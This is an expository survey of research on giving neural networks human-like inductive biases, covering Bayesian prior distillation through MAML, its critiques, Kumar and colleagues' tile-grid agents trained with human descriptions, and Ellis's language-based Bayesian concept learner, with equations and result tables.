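These older results are also relevant to the idea that practice can produce systematicity. Russin and colleagues regard language-model training as a loose form of meta-learning, because predicting the next word of a text often requires working out something new from the words before it. The models learned to combine unfamiliar elements in many cases, even though no one designed the text as a series of grammar exercises. Their success doesn't show whether a network could acquire the same bias from a human amount of language.

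## Distilling a Bayesian prior over languages into a neural network

Lake and Baroni gave their network human preferences by putting human-like mistakes into its training answers. McCoy and Griffiths (2023) instead started from an explicit prior over possible languages, sampled languages from it, and meta-trained an ordinary network on them so that it would take on the same bias. They describe this method, which they call inductive bias distillation, in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*. The journal version appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2025. Few people dispute that the meta-training helped the network learn certain artificial languages, but critics question whether it gave the network the prior that McCoy and Griffiths specified.

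### The symbolic learner

McCoy and Griffiths wanted to match a learner that Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi published in 2022. This learner receives a few strings and searches for a program that could have generated them. It builds candidate programs from simple operations, such as taking the first element of a list, and its prior favours shorter programs. Given a, aa and aaa, it infers that the language allows any number of a's. It needed ten or fewer examples to learn many patterns that resemble parts of human syntax.

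The search is slow, however. The learner takes between a minute and seven days to learn one artificial language, so running it on millions of words of English is impractical. Neural networks, by contrast, handle large, messy datasets well but generalize poorly from a few examples.

McCoy and Griffiths argue that this trade-off is a historical accident. Researchers have usually created strong biases by restricting what a learner can represent, as Yang and Piantadosi did by allowing only symbolic programs. But a network could in principle start with a strong preference for certain languages and still represent others if the data supported them.

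### Writing the prior and sampling from it

The first step is to write the bias as a probability distribution over formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an exact rule. McCoy and Griffiths defined theirs with a small set of building blocks, or primitives:

| Primitive | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| concat | Joins strings in order | concat(A, B) gives AB |
| or | Chooses one of two strings at random | or(F, B) gives F or B |
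| plus | Inserts further copies of a string at a given position | plus(AB) at the start gives AB, ABAB, ABABAB; in the middle it gives AB, AABB, AAABBB |
| synchrony | Makes separate parts of a string correspond | AABA CC BBDB, where each A in the first part matches a B in the last, and each B matches a D |

For example, these primitives can describe the language concat(A, plus(C), or(F, B)), in which every string starts with an A, continues with one or more C's and ends in either F or B. If "plus" adds another C with probability 1/2, and "or" chooses each ending half the time, then ACF has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 and ACCF has a probability of 1/8. The description therefore determines both which strings are allowed and how often each one occurs.

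Some of the primitives have counterparts in English. Repeating AB at the start of a string is like adding prepositional phrases, where A is a preposition and B is a noun phrase, as in "under the vase on the table in the library". A program builds descriptions of languages by combining primitives at random, and it produces short descriptions more often than long ones. The bias therefore favors languages that are simple *in terms of these primitives*.

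The second step is to draw languages from this distribution and then strings from each language. This turns the prior into data, which a neural network can learn from even though it has no symbols or rules of its own. The file that generates all the training data is only 21 kilobytes.

McCoy and Griffiths wrote their own primitives because Yang and Piantadosi's prior was unsuitable for training a network. When they sampled 10,000 languages from that prior, 94.4 percent contained just one string. This doesn't matter to a program that uses the prior to choose between hypotheses, but a network that learns from samples would get almost no useful training data from it. Yang and Piantadosi's program performed worse with the new primitives, so McCoy and Griffiths compared their network with the original program. The two learners therefore have different priors, and similar scores can't show that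 the network reproduced the symbolic learner's prior in particular.

### Meta-training on 25,000 languages

The third step is meta-training with MAML, the form of meta-learning that tunes a network's starting weights. McCoy and Griffiths used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates an internal memory as it goes. The network's task was to predict the next symbol.

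Each of the 25,000 episodes used a new language. In the inner loop, the network trained on between 10 and 200 strings from the language, in batches of ten. The outer loop then adjusted the starting weights according to the network's errors on other strings from the same language.

When McCoy and Griffiths merged the same 25,000 languages into one dataset and trained a network on it in the usual way, the results were substantially worse, so training on many languages was not enough by itself. They also tried transformers but kept the LSTM because distillation into transformers was less effective. The likely reason is that LSTMs are better at some of the operations that the primitives require, such as counting.

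McCoy and Griffiths use meta-learning to build a learner with a chosen bias. They do not claim that people acquire their biases this way, or that the brain stores them as initial connection strengths.

### Learning new artificial languages

McCoy and Griffiths tested the network on the 56 formal languages that Yang and Piantadosi had used, all held out of meta-training. They trained it on between 1 and 10,000 strings from each language. They measured its performance with an F-score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and compares the 25 strings to which the network assigns the highest probability with the 25 most probable strings in the true language.

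On average across the 56 languages, the meta-trained network needed about as many examples as the symbolic learner. An identical network with random starting weights needed about ten times as many to reach the same score. The meta-trained network was also much faster than the symbolic learner, taking between 10 milliseconds and two and a half minutes per language.

The two networks had the same architecture and learned each test language by the same procedure, so the tenfold difference must come from their starting weights. The difference alone does not show what those weights contain. A network might do well because it prefers simple languages, or because it has already learned useful operations such as counting and copying.

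### Learning from English

McCoy and Griffiths then trained the network on 8.5 million words that English-speaking parents had said to their children. The artificial languages had at most ten symbols and the English dataset had 17,096 different words, so the researchers replaced the network's first and last layers with randomly initialized ones of the right size. This meant that any benefit from training on the artificial languages had to come from the layers in between.

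They measured how well the network predicted new text by its perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the network is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. The meta-trained network reached 19.67, compared with 19.75 for a standard network and 19.69 for the best earlier network, a transformer. The improvement over the standard network was consistent across 40 runs but amounted to only 0.4 percent.

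A bias should matter more when data are scarce, and in many cases it did. Meta-training reduced perplexity by 11 percent, from 57.4 to 51.2, in small networks with 64 units per layer that learned from one thirty-second of the text, or about 270,000 words. In the largest networks, which had 1,024 units per layer, it reduced perplexity from 23.4 to 22.7 when they learned from half the text.

The benefit was greatest for small networks trained on little text and large networks trained on a lot, so it did not simply shrink as data increased. McCoy and Griffiths suggest that a network must first adapt its bias from artificial languages to English, and that larger networks need more text to do so. If they are right, the large networks trained on the least text had too little of it to make use of their bias.

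Readers of the *Nature Communications* article disagreed about how much the results show about children. *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, a comment on the article, argues that the simulations do not support the conclusion that language models can learn English rapidly once given such priors. The perplexity figures give some reason for caution, because the standard network did almost as well on the full dataset. Most of what either network learned about English therefore did not depend on the distilled bias.

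Average perplexity can hide improvements on rare constructions, so McCoy and Griffiths also tested the networks on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. The meta-trained network was slightly better on all four sets of pairs. Much of its advantage on two of the sets came from recursion, in which phrases of the same kind build up, as in "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue". Without the recursion items, the networks' scores on the set with plausible sentences were almost equal, at 73.3 and 73.2 percent. On most of the twelve recursion tests, the meta-trained network did better as the number of phrases grew.

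The meta-trained network also showed more priming, the tendency to predict a sentence similar to one that has just occurred. McCoy and Griffiths measured how much better each network predicted a sentence such as "The lady helped the boy in the bank" when it came immediately after the same sentence. The meta-trained network improved more in all four conditions.

McCoy and Griffiths could predict these two effects from the primitives, because "plus" produces repeated phrases and "synchrony" produces matching parts. The effects are therefore better evidence than overall perplexity that something specific carried over from the artificial languages. Still, a network would show the same effects if it had learned how to repeat and copy without learning how probable each language was.

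### When a starting point acts as a prior

MAML produces a single set of starting weights, whereas a prior is a distribution over many hypotheses. The main argument for treating those weights as a prior comes from *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (Erin Grant, Griffiths and colleagues, 2018). The paper shows that under certain assumptions, a few training steps from a chosen starting point give the same answer as Bayesian inference with a prior centred on that point.

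The idea is easiest to see with one weight, w. Suppose the value that best fits the new data is w*, the error is ½a(w − w*)², and training starts from θ. Each step of size α multiplies the remaining distance to w* by 1 − αa, so after k steps the weight is

$$w_k = w^* + (1-\alpha a)^k\,(\theta - w^*)$$

A Bayesian learner could instead treat θ as the most likely value in advance, with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) prior around it. If λ measures how narrow that prior is, the learner's most probable value after seeing the data is

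$$w_{\text{Bayes}} = w^* + \frac{\lambda}{a+\lambda}\,(\theta - w^*)$$

The two answers are identical when λ/(a + λ) equals (1 − αa)^k. With a = 1 and α = 0.5, one training step leaves half the distance to w*, which corresponds to a prior with λ = 1. Three steps leave one eighth of the distance, which corresponds to λ = 1/7. After ten steps, less than a thousandth of the distance remains, and the prior has almost no influence.

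Stopping early therefore makes the starting point act as a prior. MAML's outer loop chooses that starting point, θ, to suit many related tasks, much as a statistician might estimate a prior from a collection of similar problems, which is what the title means by "hierarchical Bayes."

The exact result applies to linear regression with a Gaussian prior over the weights, and an LSTM that predicts strings meets neither condition. The theorem is also about a prior over weights, while McCoy and Griffiths wrote a prior over grammars. Two similar grammars may require very different weights, in which case a single Gaussian around one starting point could not represent the intended distribution well. Even where the theorem holds, the network learns whatever prior works best for its architecture, which need not match the frequencies of the tasks it trained on.

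### Whether the network learned mechanisms instead

Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) argue in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* that meta-training gives the network reusable mechanisms. Their main example is a counter. If the starting weights already contain most of a counter, the network can learn any language that requires counting from relatively few strings, whether or not it has a general preference for simplicity.

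To test the role of simplicity, Goodale and colleagues generated 5,000 grammars with description lengths spread evenly over a wide range. They meta-trained some networks mostly on grammars with short descriptions and others mostly on grammars with longer ones. If a network takes on the prior in its training data, the second group should have acquired a bias toward complex languages and done worse on simple ones. They then trained all the networks on 1, 10 or 100 strings from each of nine fairly simple languages. Both groups did much better than networks without meta-training, with no clear difference between the two groups.

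Their second experiment used just one language for meta-training, chosen from the same nine. The nine belong to three levels of the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks languages by the kind of memory needed to process them. A language such as ab, abab, ababab is regular, the lowest level, because a learner only has to remember what came last. The language ab, aabb, aaabbb, written aⁿbⁿ, is context-free and requires remembering how many a's there were. The language aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which adds an equal number of c's, is context-sensitive, the next level up.

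The symbols changed from episode to episode, so the network could not memorize strings. Meta-training on a single context-free or context-sensitive language helped the network learn other languages at least as much as meta-training on the 5,000 grammars did. A single regular language gave little or no consistent benefit. Goodale and colleagues reason that if the network had copied its training distribution, meta-training on a single language should have badly hurt its learning of other languages, because the prior would have put all its probability on that one language.

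They also repeated the experiment with gated recurrent units (GRUs), which are similar to LSTMs but cannot keep an exact count. The GRUs gained nothing from the same meta-training, as one would expect if the LSTMs had benefited from learning to count.

The single-language result is strong evidence that the network does not simply copy the distribution of its training tasks, but it is weaker evidence against a looser kind of prior. In the one-weight example, the starting point makes distant answers slower to reach but not impossible, so a network meta-trained on one language could still learn another. The training episodes also contained strings of length 1 to 10 and queries of length 11 to 20. This directly rewarded rules that extend to longer strings, which may account for some of the benefit.

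The simplicity experiment measured how accurately the networks learned nine target languages, but not which rule they preferred when two rules fit the same strings. A direct test of a simplicity bias would give both groups of networks an ambiguous set such as a, aa and aaa, and compare how much probability they gave to longer strings. Two networks might differ on that test and still have similar average scores. Goodale and colleagues also trained their networks on different grammars than McCoy and Griffiths did, and used an approximation to MAML that takes less compute. They did not look inside the LSTMs for a counter, so their evidence that the networks use one is indirect.

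A ready-made counter is an inductive bias in the broad sense, since it makes a network more likely to find rules that involve counting. So on both accounts, training changed how the network generalizes, but the accounts differ on how precisely a designer can control the result. If McCoy and Griffiths are right, a designer can make a kind of language more likely by sampling it more often. On Goodale and colleagues' account, the frequencies matter less than whether the tasks require the network to learn a useful operation and whether its architecture can learn it.

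The GRU result also shows that training can't give a network a bias if its architecture can't support the required computation. The same episodes that helped one common type of network were useless to another, just as McCoy and Griffiths's own distillation worked less well in transformers. These results don't show that a human-like architecture is necessary, because none of these networks resembles a brain in detail.

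### What happens with longer training and longer strings

Tarshish and colleagues (2026) take the criticism further in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*. They argue that a prior is normally part of the objective and penalizes improbable hypotheses throughout learning. MAML leaves the objective unchanged and changes only the network's initial weights. After meta-training, McCoy and Griffiths's network learns a new language only by reducing its prediction errors on the strings it sees.

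This definition of a prior is unnecessarily narrow. Memory-based meta-learning doesn't add a prior to the objective either, but it can closely approximate Bayesian predictions. Well and colleagues also tested whether McCoy and Griffiths's network predicts strings as a Bayesian learner would.

McCoy and Griffiths trained their network on each new language for only 6 to 15 passes through the strings. Well and colleagues trained one of their 40 published networks for 55 passes. Errors on the training strings kept falling, but errors on new strings rose, which is the usual sign of overfitting. This was clearest in languages with a wide variety of strings. One such language allows any sequence between an initial a and a final b. Its test set contained 13,717 different strings, only six of which were among the network's ten training strings. In more restrictive languages, most test strings had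 already appeared in training, so a network that memorized them could still do well.

Something similar happens in the one-weight example, where the influence of the starting point disappears as the number of steps grows. A network tuned for short training may therefore have a useful bias that longer training destroys, so overfitting after 55 passes doesn't prove that it had no bias after six. But the network does differ from a true Bayesian learner, because in Bayesian inference only more data can outweigh the prior, while here the same ten strings can outweigh it if the network goes over them enough times. Well and colleagues add that McCoy and Griffiths set the number of passes by hand, and that nothing in MAML guarantees that this number produces the intended prior.

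Well and colleagues' other test concerns the F-score. Because it covers only the 25 most probable strings, a network can score perfectly without having learned the general rule. They therefore checked whether the network could tell where strings of aⁿbⁿ should end, for every n up to 1,000:

| Training strings | Longest n in training | F-score | Largest n with a correct ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.68 | 51 |
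| 100 | 9 | 0.84 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 1 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 1 | 42 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 1 | 45 |

Yang and Piantadosi's learner found the exact rule for this language, so it would be right for any n. The network went wrong at some n between 38 and 51 and ended longer strings too early. Since an LSTM can in principle count exactly, Well and colleagues attribute the failure to how the network learned rather than what it can represent.

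The table also shows considerable generalization. After seeing ten strings with at most four a's, the network could still find the correct ending of a string with 51 a's. This rules out memorization and is consistent with an imperfect counter, which would fit Goodale and colleagues' account. Ten thousand times as much data did not increase the largest n the network handled correctly for aⁿbⁿ, but more data raised it from 21 to 82 for aⁿbⁿcⁿ.

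How serious the failure is depends on the purpose. The distribution that generated the strings produces one with n greater than 38 only about once in 5 million strings. But the network was also somewhat worse than the ideal on common strings. Even with 100,000 training strings, its average error, weighted by how often each string occurs, was 0.295, compared with a best possible value of 0.273. The network had learned a good approximation to the rule that the symbolic learner found exactly.

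McCoy and Griffiths gave Well and colleagues feedback on an earlier version of the comment but do not appear to have published a reply. Well and colleagues' results weaken the claim that the meta-trained network generalizes in the same way as a Bayesian learner. They do not affect the network's tenfold advantage over a standard network, because the comment compares the meta-trained network only with the symbolic learner.

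### What MAML adds to a network

Tenenbaum and McCoy (2026), in *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks*, found that networks trained from a MAML initialization are often related to one another in an orderly way. There would be no reason to expect this if MAML merely placed the weights near a good solution. Their simplest set of languages consists of two alternating numbers, such as "5 42 5 42". After meta-training, a transformer could reach an F-score of 1.00 on any of these languages in one training step. Transformers with random starting weights scored 0.062 after five steps.

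Tenenbaum and McCoy then added the weights of a network that had learned the pair (1, 5) to those of a network that had learned (2, 6), and subtracted those of a network that had learned (2, 5). The 5's and 2's should cancel, leaving (1, 6). The resulting network produced the correct sequences although it had never trained on that pair. Over 100 such combinations, the average F-score was again 1.00. The effect was much weaker in networks with random starting weights or ordinary pretraining.

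MAML can therefore organize the solutions that are easy to reach, as well as set where training begins. Well and colleagues' description of the starting weights as a single hypothesis thus seems incomplete, because the weights also influence the direction in which each new example moves the network. However, orderly solutions are not the same as a probability distribution, and the experiment does not show that the network gives each language the probability its designers intended.

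The results were also less uniform for languages that differed in grammar as well as vocabulary. In one family, each string had two marker symbols with a certain number of filler symbols after each. Such a language can be described by the lengths of its two parts, or by the length of one part and the total. Of ten LSTMs with the same meta-training, the weights of three combined well under one description that uses the total, those of five under the description by parts, and those of two under none of the descriptions that Tenenbaum and McCoy tried. So the same training tasks can produce different internal structures in networks of the same design. All ten transformers, by contrast, followed the description by one part and the total.

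### A prior that works without changing the weights

The dispute about starting points concerns MAML. Much of it doesn't apply to memory-based meta-learning, because the weights stay fixed while the network learns a new task. *Learning to Learn a Language* (Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich, 2026) used this method to train a 300-million-parameter transformer entirely on artificial languages.

A small random system of a few dozen nodes generates each language. The nodes influence one another from step to step, and the states of eight of them determine the next byte, the unit in which computers store text. Some nodes change only every second, fourth or eighth step, which creates patterns over longer distances. The transformer trained on 150 billion bytes in which no language appeared twice, so it could predict the next byte only by inferring the current language from the preceding bytes.

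Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich then gave the transformer Wikipedia text in six languages. A learner that knows nothing about the text needs eight bits to encode each byte. After a million bytes of context, the transformer needed between 0.9 and 2.4 bits, depending on the language. It was not trained on any real text, but real text influenced the prior indirectly because they chose the generator's settings by how well the resulting model transferred to natural language.

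This shows that a transformer can acquire a useful prior over sequences from synthetic data, even though McCoy and Griffiths's distillation worked less well in transformers. It is not evidence of a *human* prior. The artificial languages share some statistics with real text, such as a few very common symbols and many rare ones, but they have nothing like nouns or verbs. The transformer resembled people most closely in a test with numbers, where it correctly chose the larger of two numerals 97 percent of the time when one was twice the other, but only 68 percent when their ratio was 14 to 15. Children's sense of quantity shows a similar pattern before they learn to calculate.

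### Distilling a prior that matches people

The work on formal languages compares networks with an ideal learner, not with people. *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths, 2024) applies the same method to a task for which human data were available. The task is to learn concepts such as "green or triangle", which people can often infer from a few labelled objects.

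Marinescu and colleagues took their prior from the Rational Rules model, which Noah Goodman and colleagues published in 2008. This model represents a concept as a logical formula, gives shorter formulas higher prior probability and allows for occasional wrong labels. It had already explained many results from experiments on how people learn concepts. Marinescu and colleagues sampled 10,000 concepts from it and used MAML to train a multilayer perceptron, one of the simplest kinds of neural network. In each episode, the network received up to 20 examples of a concept and then classified all 16 possible combinations of four yes-or-no features.

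They compared the network with people in a well-known experiment in which learners see nine objects from two categories, A and B, and then classify those nine and seven new ones. No single feature separates the categories perfectly, so people's answers reveal how they weigh a simple rule with exceptions against a more complex rule without any. The table gives the probability of choosing category A for a few of the objects, written as strings of features:

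| Object | People | Rational Rules | Meta-trained network | Standard network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0100 (seen, in A) | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| 1000 (seen, in A) | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| 0000 (new) | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| 1011 (new) | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.52 |

Across all 16 objects, the meta-trained network accounted for 95 percent of the variation in people's answers, and Rational Rules accounted for 98 percent. The standard network accounted for none because it gave every object the same probability. It had evidently learned almost nothing in its short training, so it was a weak baseline. Comparing against a network meta-trained on an equally large set of concepts from a different prior would better test whether the particular prior mattered, and would help to answer Goodale and colleagues' objection in this setting.

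The network also shared some less obvious human tendencies. In one experiment, people and the network both found a concept harder to learn when a weighted sum of the features could separate its members from non-members than when none could. In 1961, Roger Shepard and colleagues asked people to learn six types of concept, from one that depends on a single feature to one that depends on all three. The network mostly reproduced the human order of difficulty, but it reversed the second and third types when meta-training included many wrong labels, as Rational Rules does at its noisiest setting. The close match in the table came from one of the noise levels that caused this reversal, so a single setting may not reproduce both sets of human results.

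For these concepts, decades of experiments had already given researchers a prior that fits people well. Researchers have not agreed on such a prior for language. Some linguists think that children rely on general learning biases, while others think that children are born with detailed knowledge of grammar. McCoy and Griffiths propose comparing these theories by distilling a different prior into each of several networks, training them all on the language that children hear, and seeing which network learns most like a child. The comparison would be informative only if each network acquired its intended prior, which Goodale and Well and their colleagues dispute.

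## Taking priors from human descriptions and programs

McCoy and Griffiths had to write their prior down before they could distill it. For many things that people learn, nobody knows the prior well enough to do that. But people reveal parts of it when they guess a missing piece, describe a pattern or judge a new example. Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) used such guesses and descriptions to train a network to play a game with small grids (*Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*).

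### Sampling grids from people's expectations

The grids had four rows of four tiles, each red or white, so there were 65,536 possible grids. To find out which ones people expect, Kumar and colleagues used a method called Gibbs sampling with people. A participant saw a grid with one tile covered and chose the colour that would make the grid follow a very simple rule. The next participant saw the resulting grid with a different tile covered, and so on. The researchers ran 100 of these chains from random starting grids, and each chain went through all 16 tiles 15 times. In total, 272 people took part.

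A two-tile grid shows why this works. Suppose people have no preference between red and white but think the two tiles are four times as likely to match as to differ. Someone who sees a red tile next to a covered one should then guess red 80 percent of the time. Once that guess is filled in, the tiles match with a probability of 80 percent, whatever the grid looked like before. The process therefore reproduces what people expect without requiring them to state how likely a whole grid is.

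The method assumes that people choose each colour with the probability they assign to it. If everyone always chose the more likely colour, the two tiles would match every time and the samples would exaggerate the bias. The samples also combine many people's guesses, and they reflect what people expect of grids with a simple rule, which may differ from what they expect of grids in general.

Kumar and colleagues needed control grids that had similar statistics but did not come from people. They trained a small neural network to predict a missing tile in the human-elicited grids, which it did with over 99 percent accuracy. The network then took the participants' place in the sampling procedure. It would have reproduced the human distribution if it had learned people's choices on every possible grid, but it had seen only human-elicited grids, so its guesses on the random starting grids depended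 on its own biases. The control grids averaged 7.4 red tiles and the human-elicited grids averaged 8.4, a difference that was not significant.

### The tile game

The game starts with one red tile uncovered. The player uncovers other tiles one at a time, gaining a point for each red tile and losing one for each white tile, until all the red tiles are uncovered. A player who knows which patterns are common will uncover few white tiles. Kumar and colleagues scored players by the number of white tiles they uncovered, relative to a strategy that picks randomly among covered tiles next to known red ones.

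The agent was an LSTM with 120 units. It learned by reinforcement over a million episodes, each with one grid. This training is a form of memory-based meta-learning.

The agent trained only on human-elicited grids, yet it did better on new control grids than on new human-elicited ones. People did better on the human-elicited grids. Sampling tasks from a human prior was therefore not enough to give this agent the human pattern.

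### Descriptions and programs as a side task

Kumar and colleagues then gave the agent a second task during training. They asked people to describe the 500 most common human-elicited grids in enough detail for someone else to reproduce them, and collected 9 to 12 descriptions of each grid. A pretrained language model turned every description into 768 numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. While playing, the agent had to predict the numbers that belonged to the hidden grid. The training objective combined both tasks:

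$$L = L_{\text{game}} + c\,L_{\text{side}}$$

Here $L_{\text{game}}$ is the usual reinforcement learning loss, $L_{\text{side}}$ is the mean squared difference between the predicted and actual numbers, and c (about 0.49) is the weight of the side task. The agent never received a description as input.

Other agents instead predicted encodings of programs generated by DreamCoder, a system that searches for short programs and can build a library of reusable parts. The programs drew each grid by moving a pen with basic commands such as "move", "left" and "pen-down". With library learning, DreamCoder turned recurring sequences into new commands when this made the programs and the library shorter overall. One new command drew a U shape, which some people also mentioned in their descriptions.

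Three other agents served as controls. One predicted literal descriptions listing the row and column of every red tile, one predicted the hidden grid itself, and one predicted programs that DreamCoder generated without a library.

| Side task | Better on which grids? | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| None | Control | < 0.0001 |
| Hidden grid itself | No significant difference | 0.252 |
| Literal descriptions | Control | 0.0016 |
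| Human descriptions | Human-elicited | < 0.0001 |
| Programs without a library | No significant difference | 0.11 |
| Programs with a library | Human-elicited | < 0.0001 |
| People, for comparison | Human-elicited | < 0.0001 |

Kumar and colleagues trained each agent 15 times. They plot the size of these gaps but don't give numbers, and the p-values measure the strength of the evidence for a gap rather than its size.

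The agent whose side task used human descriptions played better on human-elicited grids (p < 0.0001) but worse on control grids (p = 0.021) than the agent with no side task. Predicting the hidden grid itself also improved play on human-elicited grids but did not produce the human preference for them. The agent without a side task also had different training settings, such as a smaller batch size, so comparisons among the agents with side tasks are better controlled.

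### Whether reusable abstractions matter

Kumar and colleagues think the useful side tasks worked because they compressed grids into reusable abstractions such as lines and shapes. Human descriptions were shorter on average than literal ones, and programs were shorter with a library than without one. Grids with short human descriptions also tended to have short programs, but only if DreamCoder could build a library. The difference between the correlations with and without the library was significant (p = 0.0034).

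This shows that people and DreamCoder find many of the same grids easy to compress. It is less clear that compression caused the agents' human-like performance. Human and literal descriptions differ in more than compressibility, and a language model trained on ordinary text may represent long lists of coordinates poorly. The program agents do not have that problem, since neither used language. But a significant gap in one agent and a nonsignificant gap in another do not by themselves show that the two gaps differ.

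A further control makes the explanation more plausible. When the agent had to predict the internal representation of a network trained only to fill in missing tiles, it improved on both kinds of grid but did not show the selective human pattern. A generic summary of the grids was therefore not enough to produce that pattern.

### Rules and statistics

In *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning*, Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) studied agents without side tasks on larger grids, of seven by seven tiles. The grids followed eight known rules, such as that the red tiles form a symmetrical pattern or a rectangle. For each rule, they trained a network to fill in missing tiles and used it to generate "metamers", a term from vision science for physically different colours that look the same. The metamers mostly matched the original grids in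 the number of red tiles and in how often neighbouring tiles had the same colour, but no rule had generated them.

The researchers recruited 800 people, 50 for each rule and 50 for each set of metamers, and trained separate agents on each of the 16 sets. People did better on the rule-based grids, and agents on the metamers. The reported t-values imply a gap of about one standard deviation for people and about 0.6 standard deviations in the opposite direction for agents.

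There were exceptions. People did about equally well on symmetrical grids and their metamers, while agents did better on the rule-based grids for rectangles and crosses. According to the introduction, agents beat people on metamers, but the difference was significant only in seven of the eight sets individually, not across all eight together (p = 0.341).

Players' choices on partly uncovered grids give more direct evidence. On one symmetrical grid, most of the ten people who saw it chose a tile that had to be red if the pattern was symmetrical, while the agent tended to choose one that could not be red.

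Three other architectures also did better on metamers overall: a transformer, an LSTM with an added memory, and a network designed to detect similarities between its inputs. Building in a bias toward relations did not produce the human pattern here, but changing the training task did in the 2022 study. The two studies used different grids, so their results don't directly compare architecture with training. The metamers also came from a neural network, which may have made them easier for other networks to learn, and people had a lifetime of experience with shapes.

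### Whether the agents acquired the human bias

The 2022 study treats better performance on human-elicited grids as evidence of a human-like inductive bias, but players with different expectations can get the same score. An agent that had learned only that red tiles tend to form lines and blocks might uncover few white tiles without sharing people's views about which shapes are most likely. Goodale and colleagues similarly objected to distillation, arguing that networks acquire useful mechanisms instead of the intended prior. A more direct test would give people and agents trained with side tasks the same partly uncovered grids and compare their choices, as the 2023 study did for agents without side tasks.

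The choice of training grids is another possible explanation. All the agents trained on human-elicited grids, so the control grids were out-of-distribution as whole episodes. An agent that fitted its training grids more closely would tend to do better on new grids from the same source and worse on others, even if that source had nothing to do with people. The agents that predicted literal descriptions or the hidden grid had the same training grids and did not show the human pattern, so human descriptions and library programs did add something. Researchers could test whether they add a human bias of their own by training an agent on control grids, with predicting human descriptions of those grids as a side task, and checking whether it still did better on human-elicited grids.

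Performance can also be a poor measure of abstraction in current AI models. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) compares the answers that models give to grid puzzles with the rules they state. Some of the rules relied on shortcuts that the puzzles' designers had not intended. When the puzzles appeared as images, the models were better at stating the intended rules than at drawing the correct grids.

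Kumar and colleagues stress that they tested small, artificial grids and that the method's value in realistic settings remains to be shown. Describing 500 grids cost them $1,844, and collecting enough descriptions for larger environments could be too expensive. The program method avoids that cost, but someone has to design a basic programming language for each new domain.

### Fitting a prior to people's judgments

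Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, found a way to use natural language without asking people for descriptions. His system guesses what rule lies behind a few examples, and human judgments determine which guesses it favours. It works in four steps:

1. A language model sees the examples and proposes up to about 100 rules in words, such as "the number is a power of two".
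2. A language model translates each rule into a short Python program, which determines exactly which items follow the rule.
3. The system weights each rule by how well it explains the examples and by its prior probability.
4. To predict whether a new item belongs, the system adds up the weights of the rules that include it.

With C for a rule and X for the examples, the last two steps are

$$P(x \text{ belongs} \mid X) = \sum_{C \text{ includes } x} w_C, \qquad w_C \propto p_\theta(C)\,p(X \mid C)$$

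A pretrained network turns each rule into 384 numbers that reflect its meaning, and adjustable weights θ convert these into the rule's prior probability, $p_\theta(C)$. Ellis fitted θ so that the system's predictions matched human judgments as closely as possible. The participants only had to judge examples, so the method could in principle be used where people can recognize a case but not explain their rule.

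His first test was the Number Game, in which people see a few numbers between 1 and 100 and judge which others belong with them. Suppose the first number is 16. Seven numbers in the range are powers of two and 50 are even, so a random power of two is 16 with probability 1/7 and a random even number is 16 with probability 1/50. That favours powers of two by about 7 to 1. If the prior favours even numbers by 10 to 1, even numbers are still slightly more likely. But after 16, 8, 2 and 64, the evidence favours powers of two by (50/7)⁴, or about 2,600 to 1, which easily outweighs the same prior. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025), which uses the same game, calls this preference for more specific concepts the size principle.

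Ellis compared his system with the average ratings of eight people on eight sets of examples. The system predicted these ratings closely with 50 to 100 candidate rules, while the original Bayesian model of the game used more than 5,000. The fit was clearly worse when the rules were written in Python instead of English. But this was a fairly easy test of generalization, because Ellis held out individual test numbers rather than whole sets of examples. A system fitted to people's ratings of 22 and 26 for a certain set can probably predict their rating of 24 for the same set.

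The second test used a larger dataset, from an earlier experiment in which 1,596 people learned more than 100 logical concepts, such as "the largest blue object in the set", from successive batches of shapes. Ellis's system explained 81 percent of the variation in their responses and came within 3 percentage points of their accuracy. Fitting the prior to human data was critical here, because the untuned prior depended too much on how a rule was worded. A conventional Bayesian learner matched the human data slightly less well, even with about a billion proposals and 28 logical operations chosen for the task.

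The held-out responses came from different people and different examples but mostly concerned the same concepts. Ellis therefore tested two new concepts, shapes with the most common colour and shapes with the least common colour, on 16 participants. The system, without refitting, correctly predicted that people would learn the first after two batches. It predicted four batches for the second, but people needed three. The conventional learner could not represent either concept.

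These results do not show that training alone can give an ordinary network the human prior. Ellis built the Bayesian steps in by hand and fitted only about 400 parameters. Much of the human bias may also come from the language model that generates the rules. That model was trained on human text, and any rule it never generates gets no weight.

### Beyond the prior

Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, trained an ordinary transformer on 100,000 episodes sampled from the original Bayesian model of the Number Game, until the two models made almost identical predictions. They then fine-tuned the transformer on people's judgments of 178 sets of numbers and tested it on 51 other sets. The table gives each model's correlation with people's judgments and its root-mean-square error (lower is better).

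| Model | Correlation | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bayesian model | 0.66 | 0.302 |
| Bayesian model, prior refitted to people | 0.67 | 0.301 |
| Bayesian model, prior and likelihood refitted | 0.78 | 0.166 |
| Transformer, Bayesian training only | 0.65 | 0.307 |
| Transformer, human judgments only | 0.54 | 0.221 |
| Transformer, both | 0.81 | 0.153 |

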